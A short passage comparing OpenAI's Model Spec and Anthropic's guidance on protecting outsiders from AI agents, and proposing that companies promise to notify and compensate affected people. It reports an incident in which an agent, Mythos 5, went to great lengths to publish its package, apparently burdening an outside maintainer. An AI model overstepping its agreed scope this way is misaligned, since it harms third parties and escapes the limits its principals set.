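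The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then developers', then users'. Web pages and messages from other agents have no authority by default. The Spec forbids models to take illegal actions, and it asks agents to stay within the scope agreed with the user and to limit side effects. These rules protect outsiders mostly indirectly. The user helps set the scope, so a user willing to waste a stranger's time could set a wide one, and wasting someone's time is usually legal. Anthropic's document provides for outsiders' interests more clearly, though it leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

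Both documents forbid much of what happened in 2026 but did not prevent it. Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package fell short of ideal behaviour. The maintainer can't sue anybody for breaking either document, since each is a company's guidance for its own models and contains no promise to him. A company that wanted to give him more could publish a promise to tell outsiders promptly when its agents have affected them and to pay for the damage.
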